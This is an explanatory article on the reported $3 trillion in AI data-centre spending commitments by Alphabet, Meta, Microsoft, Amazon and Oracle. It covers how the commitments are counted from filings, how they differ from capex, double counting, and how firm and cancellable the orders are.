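# Big Tech's $3 trillion in AI spending commitments

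## What was reported in October 2026?

On 30 October 2026 Bloomberg News reported that five American technology companies had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, most of it on data centres for artificial intelligence. The five are Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, a maker of database software that now also rents out computing power. According to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026), the companies have committed $1.3 trillion to leases that have not yet begun and $1.9 trillion to other orders, including equipment and energy, for a total of $3.2 trillion. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion of the total and Meta for more than $800 billion. A similar count in July, which excluded Oracle, came to about $2.4 trillion.

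Bloomberg calculated the figure by adding up obligations that the five companies disclose in their public quarterly and annual reports to the US securities regulator (Forms 10-Q and 10-K). It covers what the companies have signed for but not yet received. It excludes debt and leases that are already running, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese news report on the count. The figure is therefore well below the total the companies will have to pay in the coming years.

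The $3 trillion count was published on a Friday when the Nasdaq index fell 2.9% and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, attributed the fall partly to the cost of AI and partly to a gloomy forecast from the chipmaker Intel. The cost cited there was the $828 billion that a slightly different group of five companies may spend on buildings and equipment during 2026, whereas the $3 trillion is the total value of contracts already signed.

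### What an AI data centre contains

A data centre is a building full of computers that people use remotely. In an AI data centre, the most important computers are servers that hold accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Nvidia makes most of these chips, which are called graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google designs its own. Each accelerator needs very fast memory next to it, because running an AI model means repeatedly moving billions of stored numbers through the chip. Switches, cables and optical links connect thousands of accelerators so that they can work on one job, which is how companies train the largest models. This equipment uses a great deal of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, so the site also needs a cooling system, a grid connection or its own power plant, transformers, and batteries and generators in case the supply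 fails.

The building is the smaller part of the bill. Charles Fitzgerald, who tracks these companies' spending on a blog, quotes Alphabet's own split for the third quarter of 2026: about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. The two also wear out at different speeds. In the same remarks, which appear in Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, Alphabet gives its servers and networking equipment a useful life of about six years, and its data centres anything from seven to 40. (The wide range presumably reflects the fact that concrete outlasts cooling pumps.)

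Downing (2026), in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, reported in October that spending on US data centres had reached a record annual pace of $85 billion, up 73% in a year. That figure comes from US construction statistics, which exclude the servers and racks inside the buildings. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend more than eight times as much in 2026 on long-lived assets of every kind. The comparison is rough, since their figure is worldwide and includes Amazon's warehouses, but it gives an idea of how much of the money goes on the equipment inside data centres.

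Some of this capacity runs the companies' own search, advertising, office software and chat assistants. The companies rent out much of the rest over the internet, a business called cloud computing. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are among the heaviest users. Amazon has told investors that most of its 2026 spending is for its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services. Companies that run very large data centres for themselves and for cloud customers are known in the industry as hyperscalers.

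Hyperscalers own some of their data centres and rent others. Owning gives them more control over the design. Renting can be quicker, because a landlord may already have the land, planning permission and grid connection. The landlord also raises the money for construction. In a common arrangement, the hyperscaler rents the building, with its power and cooling, and fills it with its own servers.

### One order, from signature to depreciation

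Suppose a company signs a contract in September 2026 to buy $600 million of servers. The supplier will deliver them in early January 2027, and the company will pay in March. The company follows ordinary accounting practice and expects to use the servers for six years, the same life Alphabet assumes for its own.

Signing the contract in September doesn't change the company's balance sheet, which lists what it owns and owes on a given date. The company doesn't own the servers yet, and it owes nothing for them because the supplier hasn't delivered them. The $600 million appears only in the notes to the accounts, as a purchase commitment, which is a signed contract to buy goods or services that have not yet arrived. "Off-balance-sheet" here means only that the figure is disclosed in the notes but not counted among the company's liabilities. According to a market report on the brokerage site Webull,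 current accounting rules generally keep purchase commitments off the balance sheet until delivery.

In January the servers arrive, and the company no longer lists the commitment in the notes. Its balance sheet now shows $600 million of servers as an asset and the unpaid $600 million bill as a liability. In March the company pays the bill and records the payment as capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent in a period on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers.

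Profit has hardly moved by this point because accountants spread the cost of a machine over the years it is used, rather than charging it all to the quarter in which the company buys it. This is called depreciation, and here it comes to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2032.

| Date | Commitment in the notes | On the balance sheet | Cash paid so far | Charged against profit so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
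| September 2026, contract signed | $600m | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Early January 2027, servers delivered | None | Servers $600m, unpaid bill $600m | Nothing | Nothing |
| End of March 2027, bill paid | None | Servers $575m | $600m | $25m |
| End of 2027 | None | Servers $500m | $600m | $100m |
| End of 2032 | None | Servers $0 | $600m | $600m |

The last two columns end at the same number but reach it very differently, which is how a highly profitable company can run short of cash. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. If operations brought in $500 million in the first three months of 2027, free cash flow would be minus $100 million, even though the servers had reduced profit by only $25 million. Alphabet and Meta are in this position now, on a far larger scale.

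The commitment of September 2026 is a signed contract to buy servers, so the chief executive can't simply drop it after a bad quarter. The cost of getting out depends on the terms of the contract, which vary a great deal. The company hasn't yet spent the money, except for the deposit that some suppliers ask for. The commitment also differs from debt, because a borrower has already received the lender's money. The buyer of the servers has received nothing, and normally doesn't have to pay if the supplier never delivers.

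Leases work in much the same way. A company that signs a lease on a data centre still under construction records no liability until the landlord hands over the building. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) treated such leases as spending that is largely locked in, though it does not yet appear on the companies' balance sheets. The rating agency Moody's expects the sums to move onto the balance sheets over the next several years, as the leases begin, Fortune (2026) reported in February.

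Morgan Stanley examined seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and found roughly $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments to AI infrastructure in the notes to their accounts, compared with an estimated $770 billion of debt and lease obligations on their balance sheets. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reported the analysis in August, two months before Bloomberg's count. The two totals are similar but cover different sets of companies, so neither confirms the other.

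Probably the easiest mistake to make with the $3 trillion is to add it to a capex forecast, because a commitment becomes capex when the supplier delivers. In the invented case, an analyst who added the $600 million commitment in the 2026 accounts to the $600 million in the company's 2027 capex forecast would count one order of servers twice and get $1.2 billion. The real total includes many such orders.

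The commitments overlap only partly with capex, and the overlap is hard to measure from outside. Electricity bought under a long contract is a running cost and never becomes capex, and neither do the consumer devices that Meta has ordered and plans to sell. Rent is harder to classify because practice differs. Fitzgerald's capex figure for Amazon includes finance leases (which accountants treat much like purchases), while Amazon's own forecast is for "cash CapEx". Some capex never appears as a commitment, since a company can order and receive equipment between one filing and the next.

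### What the companies spend now

Analysts usually add up the capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft and leave out Oracle. These four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Fitzgerald's figures imply roughly $250 billion for 2024. The four plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, over 75% more than in 2025. They had spent over $515 billion of that by the end of September, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter.

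The plans grew during the year, as Fitzgerald's record of them shows (in billions of dollars):

| Company | Plan for 2026 as of January | As of July | As of October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

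Other published totals mostly describe the same plans at different dates. The $630 billion total in *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) dates from early February. The $745 billion total in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) matches the top of the range in July. Quiroz-Gutierrez's $828 billion total is higher because it includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now also contains the AI developer xAI. Without that $88 billion, the total is $740 billion.

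Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its spending plan by $5 billion between July and October because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries". Other firms were late in supplying capacity that Microsoft was counting on, and nothing suggests that Microsoft wanted it any less. This small cut is an example of how spending can lag behind signed commitments.

Spending will almost certainly rise again in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that several banks, including Evercore and Bank of America, forecast $1 trillion of AI-related capex for that year. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies alone are likely to reach that amount.

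The $3.2 trillion in commitments equals more than four years of the four companies' capex at the 2026 rate, and it exceeds the roughly $2 trillion that, by Fitzgerald's count, they have spent on capex in their entire history. Both comparisons make the commitments look somewhat bigger than they are, because the $3.2 trillion includes Oracle's contracts, some ordinary running costs, and rent, some of it due over 30 years.

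## How is the $3 trillion total put together?

Bloomberg's total adds up purchase commitments, like the server order described above, and signed leases that have not yet begun, known as leases not yet commenced. Anyone can rebuild most of it from the companies' filings.

In the table below, the figures for Alphabet, Meta and Amazon come from *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), which took them from the companies' reports for the end of September. Microsoft's purchases come from its annual report for the year to June (Microsoft, 2026), and its leases at the same date come from The Standard's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates*. Oracle's row is an estimate. All figures are in billions of dollars, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

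| Company | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet commenced | Total | Date of the figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | 924.4 | 130.5 | 1,054.9 | 30 September |
| Meta | 454.5 | 355.7 | 810.3 | 30 September |
| Amazon | 254.4 | 164.9 | 419.3 | 30 September |
| Microsoft | 228.6 | 329.1 | 557.7 | 30 June |
| These four | 1,861.9 | 980.3 | 2,842.2 | |
| Oracle (what remains) | about 40 | about 320 | about 360 | 31 August |
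| Bloomberg's total | 1,900 | 1,300 | 3,200 | |

Amazon's purchase figure is the sum of two lines in its accounts, $159.6 billion for property and equipment and $94.8 billion for energy, digital content and software. Microsoft's is the sum of $194.1 billion in purchase commitments and $34.6 billion in construction contracts. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) and Bloomberg both put the leases of all five companies at $1.3 trillion.

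The estimate for Oracle is imprecise. Bloomberg's $1.3 trillion is rounded and could be anywhere from $1.25 trillion to $1.35 trillion, so Oracle's leases could be anywhere from about $270 billion to $370 billion. By the same reasoning, its purchases could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $90 billion. Oracle's row also includes any change in Microsoft's leases between June and September, because Bloomberg used Microsoft's September figure and the table uses the June one.

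Still, $320 billion of leases fits Oracle's earlier disclosures. It had $248 billion of leases waiting to begin at the end of November 2025, TechRadar reported, up from $100 billion a quarter earlier, according to *Oracle Lease Commits*, a note from the credit research firm CreditSights. The $40 billion of purchases looks small for a company filling data centres with expensive chips. Part of the reason may be that some customers supply their own chips. Oracle told investors that most of the growth in its backlog (contracted revenue for future services) in the two quarters to May 2026 came from large AI contracts in which the customer either paid for the GPUs in advance or bought them and supplied them to Oracle.

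The mix of purchases and leases varies widely between companies. Leases make up about 12% of Alphabet's total, 39% of Amazon's, 44% of Meta's, 59% of Microsoft's and, if the subtraction is right, nearly 90% of Oracle's. Alphabet also accounts for almost half of all purchases, so its counting method affects the total more than any other company's.

July's count of nearly $2.4 trillion left out Oracle. October's total is $3.2 trillion with Oracle and about $2.8 trillion without it, so nearly half of the apparent rise since July comes from adding Oracle.

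### Checking the method

Alphabet's June figures support this account of how Bloomberg calculates its total. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for that quarter lists $811.0 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations, $85.2 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and a separate short-term lease of about $5.8 billion, also not yet begun. These add up to $902.0 billion. Bloomberg's July figure for Alphabet was $902 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*, a Chinese news brief on the count.

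The exact match makes it very likely that Bloomberg used only these three numbers. Alphabet's filing also contains a smaller figure for purchases, $707.0 billion, which covers only contracts with more than a year left, and tens of billions of dollars of guarantees. If Bloomberg had used the smaller figure or added the guarantees, its total would have been far from $902 billion.

The October figures point the same way. By then the narrower figure for Alphabet's purchases had grown to $802.1 billion. Adding $130.5 billion of leases to that gives $932.6 billion, but Bloomberg put Alphabet above $1 trillion, so it must have used the wider $924.4 billion again. (The $5.8 billion lease was due to start in the third quarter, so it has presumably dropped out.)

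The clues for the other companies are smaller. Leases are 44% of Meta's total in the table, which is consistent with the description of them as slightly less than half in 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026), a long Chinese summary of Bloomberg's article. The summary also mentions content licences among Amazon's commitments. Amazon reports those in its $94.8 billion line, which suggests that Bloomberg included the line.

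Other published totals for the same companies differ slightly. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives $1.08 trillion for Alphabet, about $25 billion more than the table. It lists the same $924.4 billion and $130.5 billion, which add up to $1.05 trillion. It also lists $98.5 billion of guarantees, but including them would bring the total to $1.15 trillion. The gap probably comes from another item. A good candidate is the estimated $24.1 billion of guarantees in Alphabet's June filing that the company had agreed to provide but whose terms were not yet final. Adding that to the table's figure gives $1.079 trillion, but this is only a guess, since the amount of these guarantees may have changed by September.

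Meta's figure also differs between sources: the table lists $810 billion in commitments, but an article Stanciuc links to puts them at $825 billion. The difference is almost exactly the $14.7 billion that Meta separately reports it might have to pay under some conditional cloud contracts.

### How the companies' rules differ

Many supply contracts leave the final price or quantity open. Suppose a company agrees to buy at least $6 billion of memory chips and at most $10 billion. Meta and Amazon would report $6 billion because they count only the minimum, while Alphabet would report $10 billion. According to Sean, the note on commitments in Alphabet's September accounts uses the maximum each contract allows.

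Alphabet seems to have adopted this rule over the summer. In its June filing, it reported $707.0 billion of "fixed or guaranteed" commitments and said it did not estimate its obligations beyond any minimum quantities or prices. Three months later the equivalent figure was $802.1 billion. Some of that $95 billion rise may reflect the new rule rather than new orders. The rule probably didn't add much more than $95 billion, because the guaranteed amounts are unlikely to have fallen while Alphabet was ordering so fast.

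The companies also differ in how they count open orders, which a supplier hasn't filled yet and the buyer can sometimes cancel. Alphabet and Microsoft include them. Amazon leaves out orders for its normal operations that it can generally cancel, and Meta counts only contracts that it can't cancel. Open orders make up most of the $122.3 billion difference between Alphabet's wider and narrower figures. If Alphabet followed Meta's rule, its total could fall by up to that amount, depending on how many of the orders it can cancel. Microsoft doesn't report its open orders separately, so outsiders can't make the same adjustment to its figures.

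The figures in the total are not all from the same date. Microsoft's report for September gives no total for purchase commitments, so Bloomberg used the one from June. That figure dates quickly, because about 87% of the purchases and construction work was due within 12 months. If deliveries were spread evenly over the year, suppliers had delivered roughly $50 billion of it by the end of September. Microsoft will also have placed new orders in those three months. The June figure is more likely too low than too high, since Alphabet's and Meta's totals both rose over the summer, but that is only an inference from two other companies.

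All this makes any ranking of the companies unreliable. Alphabet's total in the table is nearly $245 billion more than Meta's. If Alphabet reported its purchases as strictly as Meta does, its total could fall to about $840 billion, about $30 billion more than Meta's.

### What makes the total too high

Some of the money has nothing to do with AI. Meta's purchases include consumer hardware for Reality Labs, its division for headsets and smart glasses. Alphabet and Amazon both pay for content licences. Alphabet's came to $7.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, which is less than 1% of its commitments today. Amazon has a $94.8 billion line that includes digital content, energy and software, but it doesn't say how much is for content. Even if that whole line were unrelated to AI, it and Alphabet's licences would together make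 up about 3% of the $3.2 trillion. Meta's hardware and any warehouses among Amazon's property orders would add to that share.

Other items are harder to classify. Alphabet's long-term supply agreements cover parts for its inventory as well as for its own data centres. Alphabet sells consumer devices and systems built around its own AI chips, so some of those parts will end up with its customers.

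Another problem is double counting. Meta rents computing capacity from cloud companies, including Oracle. In late 2025, Oracle reported that its backlog had grown by $68 billion in a quarter and named Meta and Nvidia among the customers behind the rise.

Suppose Meta agrees to pay Oracle $20 billion for computing capacity over five years. To provide it, Oracle orders $8 billion of servers and signs a $6 billion lease on a data centre. Meta lists $20 billion in its notes and Oracle lists $14 billion, so Bloomberg's method gives $34 billion. But Oracle will use Meta's money to pay for the servers and the building, so their cost is counted twice, once in Oracle's commitments and again in the price Meta has agreed to pay. Counting that cost only once would give a total of $20 billion.

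The overlap ends before the contract does. Once the servers arrive and the lease begins, Oracle removes both from its list of commitments, and the count includes only Meta's remaining payments. The overlap is also smaller when the customer supplies the chips, as in some of Oracle's large contracts, because Oracle doesn't have to order them.

None of the five companies publishes how much of its commitments it owes to the other four, so the size of the overlap is unknown. It would have to be very large to change the total much, since even $100 billion would be only about 3% of it. Meta owes Oracle money under one contract and Oracle owes its suppliers under another, so an investor who wants to know how much each company has promised to pay should count both. The duplication matters only when estimating how much the five will spend on AI capacity between them.

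Some of Microsoft's $329.1 billion in lease commitments depends on conditions in the contracts, as BTW Media points out, so part of it may never fall due. The total also counts rent due decades from now at its full value, although a dollar payable in 2050 is worth much less than one payable today.

### What the total leaves out

Bloomberg leaves out leases that have already begun. Microsoft expects to pay $443.5 billion on all its leases, including interest. Of that, $329.1 billion is for leases that had not yet begun, which leaves about $114 billion for buildings and equipment it already has. Alphabet owed $24 billion on its existing leases in June. Bloomberg's total therefore excludes almost $140 billion of future rent for these two companies alone, though some of it is for offices and land.

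It also leaves out debt, which is easier to defend. Alphabet had $98 billion of long-term debt in June and Microsoft had $46 billion. The companies may well have spent this money on data centres already. Adding debt to commitments would mix up paying for past investment with paying for future investment. (It could also count the same servers twice, if a company borrows now to pay for equipment that it has on order.)

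Guarantees are different because the company may never have to pay anything. Alphabet has promised to cover certain payments for other companies' data centres and power equipment if those companies fail to make them. The most it could have owed was about $51 billion in June and, according to Rijo, $98.5 billion by the end of September. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet can take over the data centre lease for its own use or sublet the building. Leaving guarantees out of a count of planned spending is reasonable, but it omits a risk that nearly doubled in three months.

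Several smaller items are missing because their final cost depends on future events:

- Meta may owe up to $14.7 billion for cloud capacity over five years. The amount shrinks if the provider sells the capacity to someone else.
- Meta has clean-energy contracts lasting nine to 25 years that set no fixed volume, and it gives no total for them.
- Alphabet also excludes energy contracts without a fixed or minimum commitment.
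- As of June, Alphabet had promised to invest another $20 billion in a private company if it meets certain operational and financial targets by 2030.

Meta and Amazon count only the minimum they could owe under contracts with variable terms, so they will pay more if they order more than the minimum. The extra amount could be large, but there is no way to estimate it from the filings.

Counting only AI spending that the companies can't easily avoid would reduce the $3.2 trillion total to about $2.9 trillion. This would remove up to $122 billion for Alphabet's open orders, up to about $95 billion for its use of maximum amounts, and perhaps $100 billion for things unrelated to AI. The $2.9 trillion is before any deduction for Meta's hardware, Microsoft's open orders or contracts among the five companies. Counting everything the companies might have to pay would add existing leases, debt and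 guarantees, and bring the total to well over $3.5 trillion.

 "About $3 trillion" is therefore a fair description of the sum, as long as nobody reads much into the digits after it.

### Morgan Stanley's $3 trillion

Morgan Stanley reached a similar total in August using a different method. According to Axios, the bank found $1.1 trillion of data centre leases that had not yet started at the same five companies that Bloomberg counted. It found another $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments at those five plus Nvidia and Broadcom, which both design AI chips. Together these make $2.8 trillion, which the bank rounds up to $3 trillion.

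Morgan Stanley used the narrower June figure of $707 billion for Alphabet's purchases, where Bloomberg had used $811 billion. Morgan Stanley's total would have been about $2.9 trillion with Bloomberg's figure.

Including the chipmakers raises the total and creates another kind of double counting. When Meta orders servers that contain Nvidia chips, Nvidia has to order memory and other components to make them. The cost of those components is then counted in Nvidia's purchase commitments and again in the price Meta has agreed to pay for the servers. Bloomberg avoids this by leaving the chipmakers out.

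Only the lease figures cover the same companies in both tallies. Leases rose from $1.1 trillion in Morgan Stanley's analysis to $1.3 trillion in Bloomberg's, and Alphabet's new leases account for about $45 billion of the difference. The purchase figures can't be compared this way because Morgan Stanley's $1.7 trillion includes an unknown amount for Nvidia and Broadcom.

A third tally, by the Wall Street Journal, covered nine companies and also came to roughly $3 trillion, according to a summary in SentiSense's *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge*.

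## What have the companies agreed to buy, and can they cancel?

Most of the $1.9 trillion of purchase commitments is for chips, memory, servers, electricity and computing capacity rented from other cloud companies. None of the five companies publishes a full breakdown by type. It is hard to tell from Alphabet's disclosures exactly what it is buying, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese news report on a Wall Street Journal analysis, and the same is true of the others. All five describe their main kinds of contract, though, and Alphabet gives the most detail.

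### Supply agreements

At the end of September, Alphabet had $802.1 billion of commitments under contracts with more than a year left to run. Alphabet said that the "significant majority" of the equivalent figure for June came from long-term supply agreements, which reserve suppliers' future production of components. If these agreements made up 60% of the September total, which is probably an underestimate, they would be worth about $480 billion, or a quarter of everything the five companies have on order.

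A chip or memory maker needs years and billions of dollars to add production, and it doesn't want to build a factory for a customer who may not buy what it makes. Under a supply agreement, the customer promises to buy at least a certain amount over several years, and the supplier reserves production capacity to fill those orders. The customer orders specific parts as it needs them. The price may be fixed or move with the market, sometimes within agreed limits.

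Alphabet's agreements run through 2032, and the company expects to make most of the payments by the end of 2031, according to Sean. In June it had expected to complete its supply agreements by the end of 2030, so over the summer it either signed longer contracts or extended existing ones.

Some suppliers want security in addition to a contract. Alphabet's total includes $4.5 billion of standby letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the supplier if Alphabet doesn't. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* note for March 2026 describes a multi-year purchase agreement under which Meta set aside $5 billion that it can't use for anything else until it has bought what it promised to buy. These sums are tiny compared with the orders, so suppliers and their lenders are relying mainly on the companies' good credit. Morgan Stanley analysts quoted by Axios point out that suppliers can borrow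 against a purchase commitment from a financially strong customer and build the capacity before that customer has paid anything. A supplier that has done this will be reluctant to release the customer from its commitment, since it has a loan to repay.

Some of what Alphabet orders will go into systems it sells to customers, which are built around Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Alphabet's inventory, meaning goods held for sale, rose from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in the first half of 2026. That figure also includes phones and other devices, but the TPU systems are the most likely reason for the increase. Accountants treat equipment a company uses differently from goods it sells, which matters when an order goes wrong.

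### Servers and buildings

Companies usually buy servers and network switches with ordinary purchase orders, each for a particular quantity on a particular date. A large buyer often gives its suppliers a forecast a year or more ahead, but the forecast doesn't count as a commitment until the buyer turns it into firm orders as the delivery date approaches.

About half of the $159.6 billion that Amazon has agreed to spend on property and equipment is due in 2028 or later, so the agreements must include more than routine server orders. They may well include reserved production, as Alphabet's do, but Amazon doesn't say.

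Construction contracts are a smaller item, worth $34.6 billion at Microsoft in June. The client normally pays the builder in stages. If the client cancels partway through, it still owes the builder for the work done and usually for the cost of closing the site, and it is left with an unfinished data centre.

### Electricity

Alphabet's energy contracts last up to 26 years, and the longest runs until 2054. Most contain take-or-pay terms, which require the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity even if it uses less.

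Suppose a company agrees to buy at least 1 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year at $60 each, but its data centre needs only 700,000. The company still pays $60 million, including $18 million for electricity it didn't use. If the contract allows, it can resell the surplus at the market price, which may be more or less than $60. The seller insists on the minimum because it has often borrowed heavily to build the power plant, and its lenders want to be sure of the income.

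Ending such a contract early is expensive too. Alphabet describes the termination fees as "substantive" but gives no amounts. Before any electricity is supplied, it also guarantees some energy companies' orders for power equipment that takes a long time to deliver. In June these guarantees covered up to $7.6 billion, and if Alphabet has to pay, it may receive some of the equipment in return.

Meta's total excludes clean-energy contracts that set no minimum volume, but Meta may still be bound by them. Many wind and solar contracts require the buyer to take whatever the site produces, so the bill is hard to estimate in advance, but the buyer still has to pay it.

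### Rented computing capacity

Meta says its $454.5 billion of commitments is mostly for computing capacity from other cloud companies, servers and network equipment, energy for data centres, and consumer hardware. It lists cloud capacity first but doesn't give the share of each.

In a typical contract of this kind, the provider finds the building and the power, installs the servers and keeps them running. Meta reserves a set amount of computing capacity for several years and must pay for it even if it goes unused. The provider still owns the servers when the contract ends, though they may not be worth much by then. The provider is also responsible for getting everything built on time. It's unclear how much a delay would cost Meta because, as BTW Media points out, the company doesn't disclose in aggregate how its contracts protect it if a service starts late.

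Meta's conditional commitment to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity protects the provider if other customers don't buy that capacity. If the provider sells $10 billion of it to others, Meta has to buy at most $4.7 billion. If nobody else wants any, Meta may have to buy all of it.

The timing of this arrangement is bad for Meta, because its bill will be smallest when computing capacity is scarce and largest when there is a glut, which is also when Meta is most likely to have spare capacity of its own. The sum is small for a company of Meta's size, but any estimate of how a fall in demand would affect Meta should include it in addition to the $454.5 billion.

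### How firm the orders are

The right to cancel depends mostly on the kind of order:

| Kind of order | Example | Can the buyer get out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open purchase order | Most of the $122.3 billion gap between Alphabet's two totals | Sometimes, usually at rising cost as delivery approaches |
| Non-cancellable contract | All of Meta's $454.5 billion | Only if the supplier agrees |
| Contract with a minimum quantity | Most of Alphabet's energy contracts | It can refuse anything above the minimum, but must pay for the minimum or pay a fee to leave |
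| Contingent purchase | Meta's cloud capacity deal, worth up to $14.7 billion | No, but it owes less if the provider finds other customers |

The companies' own descriptions suggest that roughly two-thirds of the $1.9 trillion, or nearly $1.26 trillion, is firm. In June Alphabet had $707.0 billion of commitments that it called "fixed or guaranteed". Meta's $454.5 billion is all non-cancellable, and Amazon has $94.8 billion of unconditional purchases of energy, digital content and software. Amazon leaves out orders that it can generally cancel, so most of its $159.6 billion of property and equipment is probably firm too, which would raise the share to about three-quarters. The rest is Alphabet's other purchases and everything that Microsoft and Oracle have ordered, some of which must also be firm.

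A July column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) called it "wishful thinking" to expect that the big technology companies could simply turn off the spending if demand for AI disappointed, because they have had to sign expensive long-term contracts for memory, buildings and power. Many investors had taken comfort from that idea.

The companies can still stop signing new orders, though they remain committed to those already signed. If a company lost faith in AI and stopped ordering tomorrow, it would keep receiving chips for years, in smaller and smaller amounts, as its total commitments shrank.

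There is no sign that any of the five companies wants to cancel its commitments. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts in October that the company expects to "continue investing aggressively", Stanciuc reports. Microsoft warns investors that it may have to make long-term purchase commitments to get scarce supplies. In a shortage, a buyer that insists on the right to cancel risks losing supplies to one that doesn't.

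### What a buyer can do with goods it no longer needs

"Non-cancellable" means that the buyer has no right to end the contract. Axios notes that the companies could still, in theory, renegotiate their commitments, and a supplier that hopes to sell to Alphabet for another 20 years has good reason to consider a request.

Buyers and suppliers often find it easiest to agree on a delay, because the buyer can hold on to its cash for another year without the supplier losing the sale. They may also agree to swap the goods for something more useful, such as a newer generation of memory from the same factory.

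A company could also take delivery and resell what it bought. This works best for standard products. Many companies can use ordinary memory or a server full of Nvidia chips, but a half-finished TPU is of little use to anyone except Google. The resale price could also be low, because if Alphabet is selling its surplus after a fall in demand for AI, Meta and Microsoft will probably be selling theirs at the same time.

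A buyer can also refuse the goods and let the supplier sue. Under American commercial law, a supplier that resells the goods elsewhere can generally claim only the difference between the contract price and the resale price, plus its costs. Take-or-pay contracts are harsher because courts usually treat paying for the minimum as one of two ways to carry out the contract, so the buyer owes that full amount even if the seller lost much less.

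Suppose a company has agreed to buy $4 billion of memory that the supplier hasn't yet delivered. The market value of that memory then falls by 40%, to $2.4 billion, and the company no longer needs it. The contract lets the company cancel if it pays 35% of the remaining commitment. The supplier also offers to postpone the whole purchase by a year for $100 million.

| Choice | What the company pays | What it gets back | Loss |
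| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take delivery and resell | $4.0bn | $2.4bn | $1.6bn |
| Pay the fee and leave | $1.4bn | Nothing | $1.4bn |
| Wait a year, then resell at an unchanged price | $4.1bn | $2.4bn | $1.7bn |
| Wait a year, then pay the fee | $1.5bn | Nothing | $1.5bn |

If the company has to settle the matter today, it should pay the fee. Waiting costs $100 million more but gives the market time to recover. It turns out cheaper than leaving now if the memory is worth more than $2.7 billion in a year's time, which would take a rise of 12.5%. If the price falls further, the company can still pay the fee, and it will have lost $1.5 billion rather than $1.4 billion. A manager who thinks there is a decent chance of a recovery, or of needing the memory after all, would probably wait. (The example ignores interest and the cost of selling.)

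In the notes to its accounts, the company would list this contract as a $4 billion commitment, although it could leave for $1.4 billion. The $1.9 trillion total is likewise the amount the companies have agreed to pay, rather than the amount they would lose by cancelling. The gap between the two amounts depends on the goods. It may be wide for standard memory, but for computing capacity that nobody else wants, or electricity that the buyer can't resell, the loss could be close to the full price.

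### How a loss reaches the accounts

Alphabet's purchases stay off its balance sheet because the suppliers haven't delivered yet. In its September report, which Sean summarises, Alphabet says its future cash commitments are not on the balance sheet and depend on the other side performing its part of the contract. A common explanation is that Alphabet runs the purchases through special-purpose vehicles, which are separate legal entities set up to own and finance one project, but this is mostly wrong.

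Alphabet's balance sheet supports this. Its property and equipment, after depreciation, grew by nearly $75 billion in the first half of 2026. At the end of June, it owed $29.1 billion for property and equipment it had already received. If special vehicles were buying the equipment and keeping it off Alphabet's books, deliveries wouldn't add to these figures in this way.

Using a separate entity doesn't always keep assets off a company's balance sheet. In March Alphabet bought Intersect, an energy developer that falls under the accounting rules for such entities. Because Alphabet is the main beneficiary, it had to put Intersect's $5.1 billion of property and equipment on its balance sheet. Separate entities matter for some leased data centres, such as Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana, but they have little to do with orders for memory chips.

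If goods fall in value after a company has committed to buy them, the timing of the loss depends on what the goods were for. Suppose the company in the example had ordered its $4 billion of memory for products it planned to sell. American accounting rules require a company to record a loss on a firm, non-cancellable order for inventory once the goods are worth less than the agreed price, unless firm sales contracts or something similar protect it. The company would therefore immediately record a loss of about $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion, depending on how it planned to get out of the order, even if the supplier had not delivered any chips.

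If the memory were instead for the company's own servers, the rules generally wouldn't require it to record a loss before delivery. If the company went ahead with the purchase, it would record a $4 billion asset and spread the cost over six years, at about $667 million a year. A rival that bought the same memory at the new market price would record an expense of $400 million a year. Overpaying would therefore reduce the company's profit by $267 million a year for six years, but the accounts wouldn't show that amount separately.

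A company can face a larger loss later if the equipment turns out to be nearly useless. It must then check whether the cash it expects from the equipment will cover the value in its books, and write the equipment down if it won't. But companies test assets as a group when those assets earn cash together, and a data centre may serve search, advertising and cloud customers at once. Cash from a profitable business can therefore keep a company from having to write down many idle servers.

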